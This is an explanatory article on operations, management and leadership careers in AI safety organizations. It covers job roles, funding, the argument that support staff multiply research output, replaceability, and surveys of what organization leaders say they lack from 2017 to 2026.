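# Operations, management and leadership careers in AI safety organizations

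## What operations, management and executive staff do

Besides researchers, an AI safety organization needs people to pay salaries, hire staff, run training programs, supervise teams and decide what the organization will work on next. In this field, "operations" means the work that keeps an organization running: finance, legal compliance, hiring, offices, events, internal systems and project coordination. Managers direct other people's work, and executives are responsible for the organization as a whole. People in the field often use "generalist" for anyone in a non-research role who plans, manages and carries out varied projects. In a team of five, one generalist may do nearly all of this work.

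### The organizations

These jobs exist mainly in four settings. Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR study AI systems and look for dangerous behavior in them. Training programs such as MATS and BlueDot Impact bring new people into the field. Policy institutes such as GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) write analysis for governments and companies. University centers also do research, but they work under the rules of a much larger employer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, for its guide *Operations management*, that a center there struggles to attract project managers because the university fixes salaries and a business would pay them more.

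Most of the organizations are small. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organizations with 645 full-time equivalents and 45 non-technical ones with 489, an average of about ten each. More than half of the technical organizations have five people or fewer. The list mixes nonprofits with company safety teams, university groups and government bodies, and McAleese guessed what share of the staff at broader institutions worked on AI safety. A commenter from one of those institutions thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff should be counted. The numbers are only a rough guide to scale, and some organizations have grown quickly since. BlueDot Impact went from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

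Donors pay for most of this work, and one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, far outspends the rest. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some organizations draw on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of that research nonprofit's 2025 fundraising. Every grant has an end date, so staff must forecast how long the money will last (the "runway"), apply for the next grant and report on the last one. The grants also push organizations to grow. Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to bring it bigger plans, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a three-year, $68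 million renewal.

Many of these organizations came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. People in the movement looked for large problems that few others were working on, and many chose AI well before most governments took an interest. The organizations' funding also has roots in EA. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to EA, which put it years ahead on AI safety, according to *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, from the technology news site TNW. One exception to these EA origins is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, before the movement had a name. EA's habits persist in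 how people work. 80,000 Hours describes workplaces where staff make rough numerical estimates of a project's impact, with confidence intervals, and give each other direct feedback. It says newcomers who don't talk this way can struggle to get their recommendations acted on.

### How a nonprofit is built

A US or UK nonprofit has no owners. Its board of directors or trustees has legal control, and appoints and can dismiss the executive director, who hires and leads the staff. American charities usually hold 501(c)(3) status, a tax category. GovAI, which has offices in London and Washington, lists this status in its 2026 job advertisement *DC Chief of Staff*. Boards are small. Manifund counts six board members across the British and Swedish arms of the Astralis Foundation, which has 12 staff, and two at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A new project can put off setting up its own legal entity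 and board through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity houses it. The sponsor receives the donations, pays the staff, files the accounts and carries the legal responsibility, usually for a percentage of the project's income. Manifund, for example, houses the funding initiative grantmaking.ai. The project gives up some independence, because the sponsor's board makes the final decision on how it may use the money.

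### The jobs

Most public descriptions of these jobs come from employers' advertisements or from 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to pursue such work. They describe what an employer hopes someone will do, and the actual work is probably less orderly.

Finance and compliance work is the easiest to picture. In summer 2026, Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford with 15 staff, was hiring the second member of its operations team. According to Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026), that person manages payroll, bookkeeping and payments through outside firms, prepares grant reports, maintains leave and visa records, looks after IT and cybersecurity, runs the office, and organizes a research retreat every quarter. Their decisions are mostly about how to do the work, such as which contractor to hire, how to set up a new employee, and what to automate. Some of the work leaves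 little room for error, since everyone has to be paid on time every month.

A recruiting lead treats each vacancy as a project. Working with the team that is hiring, the lead writes the criteria, approaches promising people, designs a work test (a sample of the job for applicants to do) and decides what the organization still needs to find out about each candidate. At LawAI, candidates for head of operations go through five stages: a form, a screening call, a two-hour work test, interviews and a paid trial of a day or more. Between hiring rounds, the lead maintains a network of contacts. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes the hard part of the job as noticing when an otherwise strong candidate would be a poor fit.

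Program managers design a fellowship, workshop or conference, decide what would count as success, and then run it. The scale can be considerable. GovAI reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for a fellowship program with just over 100 participants. A program manager may also influence what research gets done. MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones, called mentors, and takes about 300 fellows a year. Its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* finds possible mentors, gathers evaluations of them and is responsible for the process of choosing which ones the program will support. Fellows work on their mentors' topics, so this choice largely determines what they study.

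Research management is a less familiar role. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, mentors and fellows at MATS meet for 30 minutes a week by default and talk only about the research. The research manager helps the fellow with everything else, starting with accountability for getting the work done. According to MATS's *Research Manager* description, the manager spends most of the day talking with fellows and mentors about where a project is going and what it needs, and may also give feedback on draft papers. Elsewhere the job involves more planning, such as setting goals, coordinating a project and arranging logistics. Research managers need to follow the research, but in less depth than the researchers, who still make most of the scientific decisions.

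A chief of staff takes over part of a leader's own work. *Chief of Staff* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, describes an unusually full version of the job. The chief of staff runs the weekly executive meeting and a second weekly meeting of team leads, controls the president's calendar, mediates between executives and makes some decisions on the president's behalf. One stated aim is for the organization to be able to run without the president for two weeks or more. GovAI's chief of staff in Washington handles the work, decisions and relationships there that would otherwise fall to the executive director, finds the office, and manages hiring rounds from start to finish, including the search for a head of US policy. An executive assistant also saves a leader's time and may sit in on minor meetings, so the two jobs overlap, but a chief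 of staff can decide more without asking. To decide well, a chief of staff has to know how the leader would have handled the matter, and both employers put judgment high among their requirements.

A chief operating officer (COO) helps make the organization's strategic decisions and builds the systems to carry them out. LawAI's advertisement covers two grades of the job. A director of operations would lead the operations team, set budgets, model the runway several years ahead, report on finances to the board and settle who may decide what. A COO would do all that and also coordinate the executive team, manage further departments and run the organization from day to day, so that LawAI's director can concentrate on strategy.

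Whatever else they delegate, executive directors set the organization's overall direction, answer to the board, and handle the relationships that nobody else can, including those with the main funders. In *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation seeks a chief executive who can set out an ambitious and workable vision for the next five years. The foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from one donor to support research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate. In small organizations, executive directors also stay close to the staff. For example, Forethought's director, Max Dalton, meets the most junior operations person once a month.

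### Hard and soft operations, context and alignment

People in the field divide operations into hard and soft. Hard operations are specialist functions with outside professional standards, such as accounting, payroll, legal work and human resources. A payroll clerk from any industry can tell whether the figures are right, and an organization can buy the service. Impact Ops sells finance, recruitment and legal entity setup services to nonprofits, many of which work on AI safety. Soft operations are program management, talent management and general coordination, where many decisions depend on knowledge of the field. Choosing mentors for MATS is soft because staff can't use a professional standard to decide which lines of research deserve more people.

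A single task can fall on both sides of the boundary. Filling in a visa application is legal work, but how much legal risk the organization should accept over visas, an example from 80,000 Hours, depends on what its leaders value and how badly they need the person.

Employers use the word "context" for working knowledge of AI safety's arguments, organizations, people and priorities. For example, leaders who think AI could transform the world within a few years may want to spend sooner than an ordinary charity would. A finance director who doesn't know this could keep proposing budgets that would be prudent elsewhere but don't suit the organization. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced professionals often fail early in the application process because they lack context, and receive only a vague rejection. Employers usually look for less context when filling well-defined jobs, such as building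 an HR system.

Mission alignment is commitment to the organization's purpose, here reducing severe risks from AI. A recruiter shows it by referring a strong runner-up to another safety organization, which takes time and doesn't benefit the recruiter's own employer. Mission alignment is separate from knowledge of the field. A manager new to the field may care a great deal about AI risk and know little about who works on what, while a long-serving employee of an AI company may know everyone and not share the goal. How much alignment a job requires may also depend on the employer's size. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, a short essay on EA organizations, makes this case by comparing the first employee of a three-person startup, who has to believe in the product, with one more hire at Goldman Sachs, who does not.

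### From five people to a hundred

A team of five can manage with few systems because everyone knows what everyone else is doing. In 2021 Amrit Sidhu-Brar handled payroll, compliance, HR, accounting and office management for the Center on Long-Term Risk in London while working 70% of full time, and also freelanced for other organizations, according to *AMA we work in operations at EA aligned organizations ask us*. He now directs operations at Forethought, where operations for 15 staff has turned out to be enough work for two people.

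Senior titles can be misleading at small organizations. SaferAI, a research group that McAleese put at 14 staff, wanted a COO who would personally run both fundraising and hiring. SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer* (2025) lists duties that include identifying possible funders, writing proposals and budgets, and forecasting when the money will run out. A larger organization would divide these tasks among several people.

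Informal ways of working have usually broken down by the time an organization has about thirty people. New staff don't know who decides what, and if only one person knows a procedure, nobody can follow it when that person is on holiday. The head of operations spends less time doing tasks and more time designing how others will do them. LawAI wants its new operations leader to turn a team of generalists into specialists, each responsible for a function. Programs add layers of management too. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* is expected to move from supporting fellows directly to leading three or four research managers who support them.

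Growing from thirty to a hundred staff requires different experience from the earlier stage, and 80,000 Hours treats having led operations through either stage as a top qualification. It knows of one AI safety nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. Few organizations in the field have grown this much, so the clearest account comes from an adjacent field. At GiveWell, which funds global health work, chief operating officer Sai Jahann oversees separate teams for grants administration, people operations, recruiting and technology. Jahann says people operations there had always been quite manual, which was fine when a dozen or so people joined each year. At the current rate of growth, adding more staff to the same processes no longer works, and the team has to build proper systems first.

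Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, had 217 staff by Manifund's count in November 2026, of whom 119 worked on grants. The other 98 included everyone in operations, communications and donor partnerships. Forethought had one operations person among 15 staff at the time it advertised. Size can explain only part of the difference, because a grantmaker that also advises donors needs departments that a research group doesn't.

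## The argument that support roles multiply research

An operations associate at a research nonprofit doesn't publish research, so the argument for the job is that it helps other people get more done. 80,000 Hours calls people in these roles "multipliers" and gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it credits the operations team with enabling researchers to spend more than 95% of their working time on research.

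People who make this case often conflate three claims. The first is that a role is hard to fill, so employers search for months or give up. The second is that the role is a bottleneck, so more of this work would raise output more than anything else the organization could add. The third is that the job is a high-value choice for a particular person, after accounting for that person's other options and who would otherwise have done the job.

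A support role can be hard to fill without being a bottleneck. 80,000 Hours has seen several organizations struggle to hire a good bookkeeper, but an organization that can buy bookkeeping from an outside firm loses little while it searches. A role can also be a bottleneck but easy to fill. An overworked team may badly need an office manager and find fifty suitable applicants within a week of advertising. It then makes little difference which of them takes the job.

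### Counting the hours

In a hypothetical team of 20 researchers, each works 40 hours a week and loses 6 of them to booking travel, chasing reimbursements and sorting out visas. A good operations hire cuts those 6 hours to 2, which frees 80 hours a week across the team, the equivalent of two full-time posts. A twenty-first researcher would have added only 34 hours, after losing 6 to administration. Losing 2 hours leaves 38 out of 40, which matches the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of 95%, but the initial 6 hours are a guess.

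The same operator would add 16 hours to a team of four, less than half of what a fifth researcher would bring. On these numbers, a full-time operator adds more hours than an extra researcher once the team has nine researchers.

Much of that difference arises because four people don't need a full-time operator. If someone hired for one day a week still got them down to 2 hours each, they would gain 2 hours for every hour of operations work, as the team of 20 does. 80,000 Hours goes further and holds that operations becomes dramatically more important as a team grows from 5 people to 30 or more. That is true only if administration per person grows with the team. The simple arithmetic doesn't show such growth, but it probably happens, because more people have to agree on things and informal habits stop working.

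The arithmetic also assumes that every freed hour goes to research and that all research hours are equally valuable. A researcher who gets four hours back may spend them on email. An hour of a senior person's time may be worth several of a junior's, which is the usual argument for executive assistants. In 2018 the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Tanya Singh, then assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Donors couldn't buy more of Bostrom's time, because the institute already covered his salary, but an assistant could free several hours of it a week. According to the podcast, Singh's wider work at the institute freed more than an hour of other people's time for each hour she worked. That is roughly the kind of ratio the example depends on, though nobody seems to have measured it.

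Tara Mac Aulay is a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission can change the world*, she argued that good operations people let an organization do "qualitatively different work" instead of more of the same. Someone who knows how every project runs can sometimes find a way to do one that looked impossible. A conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, which took mostly operational skill, may be an example. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed operations staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, told 80,000 Hours that the conference probably mattered more than any single piece of recent research. If Mac Aulay is right, counting hours, as the worked example does, undervalues the best operators. Her claim is also much harder to check than an hour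 count, because there is no record of what organizations failed to do for lack of good operations staff.

### The next-best hire

The comparison so far has been between a good operator and no operator, but an employer that loses its first choice usually hires its second. Suppose the runner-up would have cut administration to 3 hours per researcher, freeing 60 hours. The first choice would then free 20 more hours than the runner-up, or half a post. In the team of four, she would free 4 more.

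*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* takes the replaceability argument to its limit by claiming that a research assistant or programmer makes no difference if someone else would have done the job equally well. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* gives a reason to expect that someone else often could, because non-research jobs at effective nonprofits often ask for little more than a year of loosely defined experience, and hundreds of people in EA want them.

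80,000 Hours did much to spread the argument and then partly took it back. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologized for sometimes presenting a worker's direct impact as close to zero, which may have put people off good jobs. It cautioned that the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, that the top candidate might be far better than the runner-up, and that the runner-up is now free to do something useful elsewhere.

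If there was a one-in-four chance in the example that the team would otherwise have hired nobody, the first choice's expected contribution is 35 hours (a quarter of 80 plus three quarters of 20).

A candidate's contribution also depends on what happens to the runner-up. Two teams of 20 might each have one vacancy, with three candidates who would free 80, 60 and 45 hours. If the best candidate applies, the teams gain 80 and 60 hours. If she doesn't, they gain 60 and 45. She therefore adds only 35 hours across both teams, because her applying moves the runner-up to the second team, where he frees more hours than the third candidate would have. If there were a third vacancy, all three would be hired, and one post would be empty without her, so she would add the full 80 hours.

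The value of taking a job therefore depends on whether the chain ends with someone leaving the field or with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty. A shortage anywhere in the field raises the value of taking jobs that look easy to fill. 80,000 Hours argues that leaders' dollar estimates of a hire's value, which already allow for replacement, leave out this benefit to other employers.

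One problem is that the runner-up may not stay in AI safety. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that a person who takes a job from someone about as suitable may mostly be advancing that other person's priorities, which can be quite different. This is probably a bigger worry in operations than in research. Mac Aulay recommends operations partly because the skills transfer, and said she could work on AI, biological risk or global health. The candidate who came second to her could also move between these fields.

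This does not automatically favor research jobs, which also have runners-up, often many of them. Someone choosing between an operations job and a research job has to subtract what the runner-up would have achieved in each.

### When one weak task spoils the rest

In the worked example, operations adds hours to a total. The economist Michael Kremer's model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) instead multiplies the contributions of tasks together. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, failed at the launch temperature.

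Let *q* be the share of a product's maximum value that remains after a worker has done a task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, the output of a process with *n* tasks is

*Y* = *nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

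Suppose an organization has five tasks, one of them operations, and does each at 0.95. Its output, the product of the five, is 77% of the maximum. If operations drops to 0.6, output falls to 49%, a loss of about 29 points. In a weaker organization that does the other four tasks at 0.7, the same drop in operations takes output from 23% to 14%, a loss of about 8 points. Both lose 37% of their output, but the stronger organization loses more points, so it should be willing to pay more to prevent the drop. Kremer's general result is that better skill at one task is worth more when all the other tasks are done well, so firms that already have strong workers bid the most for another. He offers this as one explanation for why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

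The model therefore gives a strong research team a formal reason to worry about weak operations, but no reason to rank operations above research. Every task enters the formula in the same way, and a small fixed increase in *q* is worth most where *q* is lowest, which may be hiring in one organization and research in another.

Kremer's evidence doesn't settle whether the formula fits a nonprofit. It consists of broad patterns in wages, firm size and trade, and he grants that each could have other causes. He also describes exceptions. An orchestra, for example, may depend more on its violinist than on its cellist. The multiplication also no longer holds if a second worker serves as a backup, as in an airplane cockpit, and it then makes sense to pair the strongest worker with the weakest.

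Much operations work looks more like these exceptions. An outside accountant can redo the books, and a late reimbursement annoys a researcher but doesn't make her results wrong. Losing charitable status over a missed filing would be closer to the O-ring failure, as would a failed visa application for the one person who can lead a project. The model seems to fit a small number of serious failures but not most day-to-day operations work.

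### Wildeford, Rowe and the commenters

The best-known recent debate about the value of support roles took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post of a few sentences. In *Peter Wildeford's Quick takes*, Wildeford (2024) urged more people to consider operations, management and other "doer" careers. He thought these careers often did more good than research, especially at the margin, and deserved more status. He cited his own career as evidence. He had been an average or below-average researcher before moving into management, and he believed the move had probably produced at least a dozen researchers who wouldn't otherwise have been doing the work.

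Will Aldred, a commenter, replied by citing Abraham Rowe, who had been chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities for four years as it grew from around 10 staff to over 100. Rowe doubted that his operations work had been particularly impactful, because operations staff are relatively easy to hire. Wildeford had been there for several of the same years, and Aldred asked how two people with so much shared experience had reached nearly opposite conclusions.

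Rowe then joined the discussion and narrowed the disagreement. By operations he meant finance, HR, legal and other back-office work. He counted founding an organization or running its programs as "doer" work and rated both highly. He thought senior operations roles were probably harder to fill than junior ones. He also noted that Wildeford hired for many research jobs while he himself hired for many operations jobs, so each might be generalizing from his own applicants. He agreed that more people should choose doing over research, though he would prefer that more people earn money to donate than do either.

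By the end, Rowe and Wildeford were mostly making different claims about different jobs. Rowe's doubt was about how many other qualified people would take a back-office post if he didn't, while Wildeford was mainly talking about how much a manager can get done. A role can have a large effect and still be easy to fill. In that case, the organization benefits a great deal from having someone in the role, but the individual makes less difference by taking it.

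In other comments, Chris Leong suspected that fewer people can do useful AI safety research than good operations work, partly because someone who cares most about another cause may still be happy with an operations job in AI safety. Brad West argued that staff from the movement have no net effect if they perform no better than the outsider who would have got the job. He also argued that founders and funders are much harder to replace than support staff.

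Joseph Lemien made a different objection, which is that bad accounting hurts an organization more than very good accounting helps it, because very good accounting only lets the organization know how much money it has. Kremer's formula has the same feature, since *q* cannot exceed 1 and a task done at 0.98 can barely improve. 80,000 Hours, on the other hand, sees a big difference between good and excellent operations staff. Both views are plausible if they describe different work. There is little room to excel at payroll, but much more in choosing which researchers a training program should support or whom to invite to a conference.

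Lemien also questioned whether anyone can subtract what the runner-up would have contributed. A finance lead has never met the person who would have had the job instead, and how someone performs at one organization is weak evidence of how they would perform at another. This is a fair objection to the runner-up's "3 hours" in the worked example, and nobody in the thread offered data to replace that figure.

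### What AI agents could change

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software, can reduce researchers' administrative work and raise the value of an hour of research. Suppose that, in the example, agents cut each researcher's administration from 6 hours to 3 without an operator. An operator who then cuts it to 2 frees 20 hours for the team instead of 80. She is worth as much as before only if each of those hours has become four times as valuable.

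The fullest 2026 account from inside this field comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes Webster's full-time job as AI enablement lead, a role then only a few months old that involves training colleagues, setting up tools and writing guidance. Abhi Kumar, who works on farm animal welfare grants, built a tool that sends several agents to gather information about a possible grantee and then drafts the write-up. Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher, reports working 5 to 10 times faster with teams of agents. A gain that size across a whole research team would more than make up for the time lost to administration in the example, but the figure is self-reported and Binder is the organization's heaviest AI user.

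Webster also says that handing a task to an agent sometimes takes longer than doing it, and that people can feel fast while producing only more text. Nearly all the successes Webster describes are in research and grantmaking. The closest example to routine operations is an agent that files useful chat messages in a searchable database, so the account is weak evidence about payroll or recruitment. In May 2026 Webster predicted that within 12 months the organization would have agents that had their own accounts and that staff could treat like remote coworkers.

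Forethought planned to give its new operations hire substantial areas of work to run from the start, such as payroll. An employer may want a person to be answerable for these tasks even if an AI agent does them, so the plan doesn't show that agents can't do them.

Economic theory gives reasons to expect both gains and losses from automation. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adapts Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply together, the worker's income can rise while automation is only partial. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who no longer does the scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation. Gans thinks displacement may be more direct in clerical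 work, and finds the effect on pay harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which a top job can survive while the less expert job below it disappears. An AI safety nonprofit, for example, could keep a chief operating officer, who would be busier, but no longer employ an operations associate.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* argues that demand for experienced people will grow because organizations handing more work to AI will need managers who can check the output, train colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of people and AI agents. Webster's job fits part of that description, but the rest is still a forecast.

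Agents may also become good at research before they become good at coordinating people. That would help managers but weaken the usual argument for operations, which is that saving researchers' time is valuable because their time is scarce. Saving it would matter less if agents could supply research cheaply. The scarce work would then be choosing what agents investigate, checking their findings, and getting a company or government to act on them. Program managers and executives already do a lot of that. If agents learn administration first, there will be fewer junior operations jobs, while senior ones will last longer. In either case, management that relies on judgment looks safer than processing invoices, at least until agents can coordinate people too.

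## What organization leaders say they lack, 2017 to 2026

The claim that operations is a bottleneck spread through this field largely because of surveys of leaders. 80,000 Hours ran the early ones, and its 2018 article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism drew mainly on the 2017 results. Later surveys asked different people different questions, and respondents put less emphasis on operations in general and more on senior posts.

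### The 2017 and 2018 surveys

The series began in August 2016, when 80,000 Hours asked 16 EA organizations about their hiring needs for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). A year later it gave a longer questionnaire to 38 people, most of them senior staff at 17 organizations. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a response rate of 86%. Most respondents completed the questionnaire at an annual gathering of EA leaders in Oakland. Excluding funders, only about ten worked at organizations where AI was a main concern, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The rest included people from animal welfare, global poverty and movement-building groups.

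Respondents marked the kinds of talent their own organization needed and the kinds EA as a whole needed. Operations got 23 mentions, 10 for respondents' own organizations and 13 for EA as a whole, and tied for fifth place out of 19 options. Good judgment about what matters got 41, and generalist research and management got 33 each. A leader who marked operations both times counts twice in the total. "Administrators / assistants / office managers" was a separate option with 16 mentions, and leaders who considered that work part of operations could have marked either option or both.

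For the operations article, 80,000 Hours ranked the same data differently, leaving out options that weren't types of job, such as good judgment and policy expertise, and using only the answers about respondents' own organizations. That moved operations up to third, behind generalist research and management. Using only those answers is defensible because leaders know their own organizations best, but 10 mentions is thin support for calling operations "one of the biggest bottlenecks". The written comments were stronger than the counts. One leader wrote, "We desperately need top-notch operations people."

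80,000 Hours repeated the survey in June 2018 and reported the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). 37 people took part, about two-thirds of those it approached. They could pick up to six kinds of talent for each question. Operations came first with 41 mentions, followed by management with 37 and generalist research with 33.

Some of that rise may be real, but the survey had also changed. 80,000 Hours had replaced the good judgment option, which came top the previous year, with one about "the hustle" to set the right priorities, which got only 25 mentions. It also publicized the operations shortage that year in the article and two podcast episodes, so some respondents may have heard the claim before they answered.

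A bigger problem is that the counts are better evidence of demand than of scarcity, because neither survey asked whether operations staff were hard to find. The 2018 question was what organizations would need more of over the next five years. An organization that plans to double in size will need more operations staff even if it can hire them easily. Respondents do seem to have taken supply into account to some extent, since philosophers came last in both years and 80,000 Hours attributed this to a glut of philosophy graduates.

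### The dollar estimates

In the same surveys, leaders put dollar values on hires, and EA readers discussed the figures widely. In 2017 leaders estimated how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for another three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. The means were $7.6 million and $1.2 million.

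One answer accounts for much of the gap between the mean and the median at the senior level. 80,000 Hours calculated that the senior mean falls to $3.6 million without it. About 24 people answered, so that one leader must have named a figure of roughly $100 million. The median better reflects what a typical leader thought, though the mean would be the right number for adding up the value of many hires if the extreme answers were accurate.

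In 2018 the senior median tripled to $3 million, while the mean stayed similar at $7.4 million. The junior median rose to $450,000. A typical senior hire is unlikely to have tripled in value in ten months, so differences of this size are probably noise.

None of these figures is specific to operations. Senior hires, for example, included directors of research and chief executives as well as directors of operations. 80,000 Hours also asked two managers about operations hires alone. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute put the value of an excellent operations hire toward the high end of the survey results, including the multimillion-dollar answers for senior staff, and said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants. Kyle Scott, who managed operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and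 a good senior one at $5 million. His junior figure is close to the 2017 median for junior hires, and his senior figure is five times the median for senior hires. However, only two people gave these estimates, both managers of operations staff, and 80,000 Hours approached them to confirm an impression it already had.

80,000 Hours soon lost confidence in the exercise. It advised readers of the 2018 results not to let the dollar figures change their views much, and in 2019 added that the precise numbers were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers. Respondents had answered quickly, and some may have read the previous year's results before answering. They were also valuing someone they had already found and trained, who is worth more than the chance to fill a vacancy.

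In 2024 David Moss and Willem Sleegers of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from EA's core organizations. They broke the question of what organizations lack into parts.

| Survey | What the money would make up for | Junior hire (mean) | Senior hire (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three more years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
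| 2018 | A recent hire having to stop work for three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Leaving the role unfilled | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 | EA as a whole not gaining a person of this caliber | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

In the 2024 numbers, the first choice's advantage over the runner-up is about a third of the value of filling the role, so leaders expect to keep roughly two-thirds of that value if their first choice turns them down. This is the closest the field has to data on replaceability, though again it covers all kinds of jobs.

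80,000 Hours maintains that the earlier figures allowed for replacement, while Moss and Sleegers give the lack of any such adjustment as one reason those figures were so high. The original wording doesn't settle the matter, because respondents had to imagine one person being unavailable for three years but weren't told whether to assume they would hire somebody else. Some probably assumed they would and others didn't, which may partly explain why the answers varied so much.

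The 2024 estimates have their own problems. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. A commenter pointed out that the last figure for senior staff is 16 times the first choice's advantage over the second, which would imply that one person goes on to fill 16 senior jobs. Moss replied that the proper comparison is with an unfilled role, which gives a ratio of about five. That ratio is more believable, but the confusion shows how easily someone choosing a job could misread the numbers. For a candidate with an offer, the most relevant figures are $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one, each the smallest in its column.

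### Easier to hire, then harder again

The apparent shortage of operations staff shrank soon after it topped the list. In the 2019 survey of the same leaders' forum, which 33 of 56 invitees answered, operations fell from first place to sixth and lost more mentions than any other skill, while management stayed near the top. When asked what held them back besides money and talent, leaders most often cited too little capacity to manage and train new people.

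80,000 Hours has revised its operations article more than once since then. In 2020 it added a note that several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, that there were fewer openings and more competition for them, and that employers were finding it easier to hire people from outside EA. It thought its article had contributed by interesting more people in the work. In the current version, it now says instead that the growth in EA funding in 2021 and 2022 created a need for more operations staff.

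Around January 2022, an anonymous poster who worked in policy asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the bottleneck was worse than ever. Senior people from at least three organizations had given the poster that impression. The hirers who replied disagreed with each other.

Abraham Rowe said he had never seen a shortage of operations candidates. One opening around 2018 had drawn at least 50 applications worth reading, including two or three from highly skilled candidates. By the time of the thread, he was at a different employer and getting more than 100 applications per opening, about ten of them from highly skilled candidates. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported the opposite. Over the previous year, this person had received more referral requests for operations than for any other kind of role, and at least ten organizations or projects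 had mentioned struggling to hire operations staff.

Rowe thought remote work might explain the difference. Both of his employers were fully remote, so they could recruit anywhere. Most of the organizations that other commenters described as struggling seemed to want people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an operations salary doesn't go far and a graduate could earn much more in a technical job.

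This is plausible, but Rowe's employer at the time, Rethink Priorities, also worked on many causes, and Rowe agreed with a commenter that this gave it more people to choose from. An organization that wants someone committed to reducing AI risk has a smaller pool wherever the job is based. The discussion covered only a handful of employers, too few to separate the two explanations.

A former operations worker at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley gave the most useful answer, rating the need for each kind of role separately. A 10 meant the need was so severe that an employer would pay a $20,000 hiring bonus. Junior project managers got a 5, experienced project managers and chief operating officers a 7, people managers an 8, and chiefs of staff and personal assistants a 9. Rowe then remarked that other people seemed to be describing a lack of executives, which he thought was odd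 to call operations. He agreed that founders and executives were much harder to find. The original poster confirmed that "severe bottleneck" had referred to executive directors, and by then the two sides no longer disagreed much.

### Surveys of AI safety employers

The next survey to focus on AI safety barely covered operations. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, approached 54 AI safety experts in 2023 and heard from 19. Asked which groups the field should do more to reach, respondents put information security experts first, followed by machine learning academics and PhD students. In written answers about technical AI safety, some respondents did call for senior researchers and "executors", people who get projects done.

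Attendees at the 2024 forum rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit, at an average of 6.8 on a 7-point scale. They also rated several management skills highly, but gave philosophical training an average of 3.0. However, these ratings were for the EA movement as a whole, and the organizers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on decisions about EA's brand and funding. Moss and Sleegers also sent a shorter survey to around 100 other organizations but received only seven replies, possibly because many emails went to junk folders.

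In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. *Survey results* (2025) reports that employers had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. Unlike the earlier surveys, this one asked AI safety employers about hiring difficulty. But 80,000 Hours published only a short newsletter summary, without the exact question or the number of leaders who named each group.

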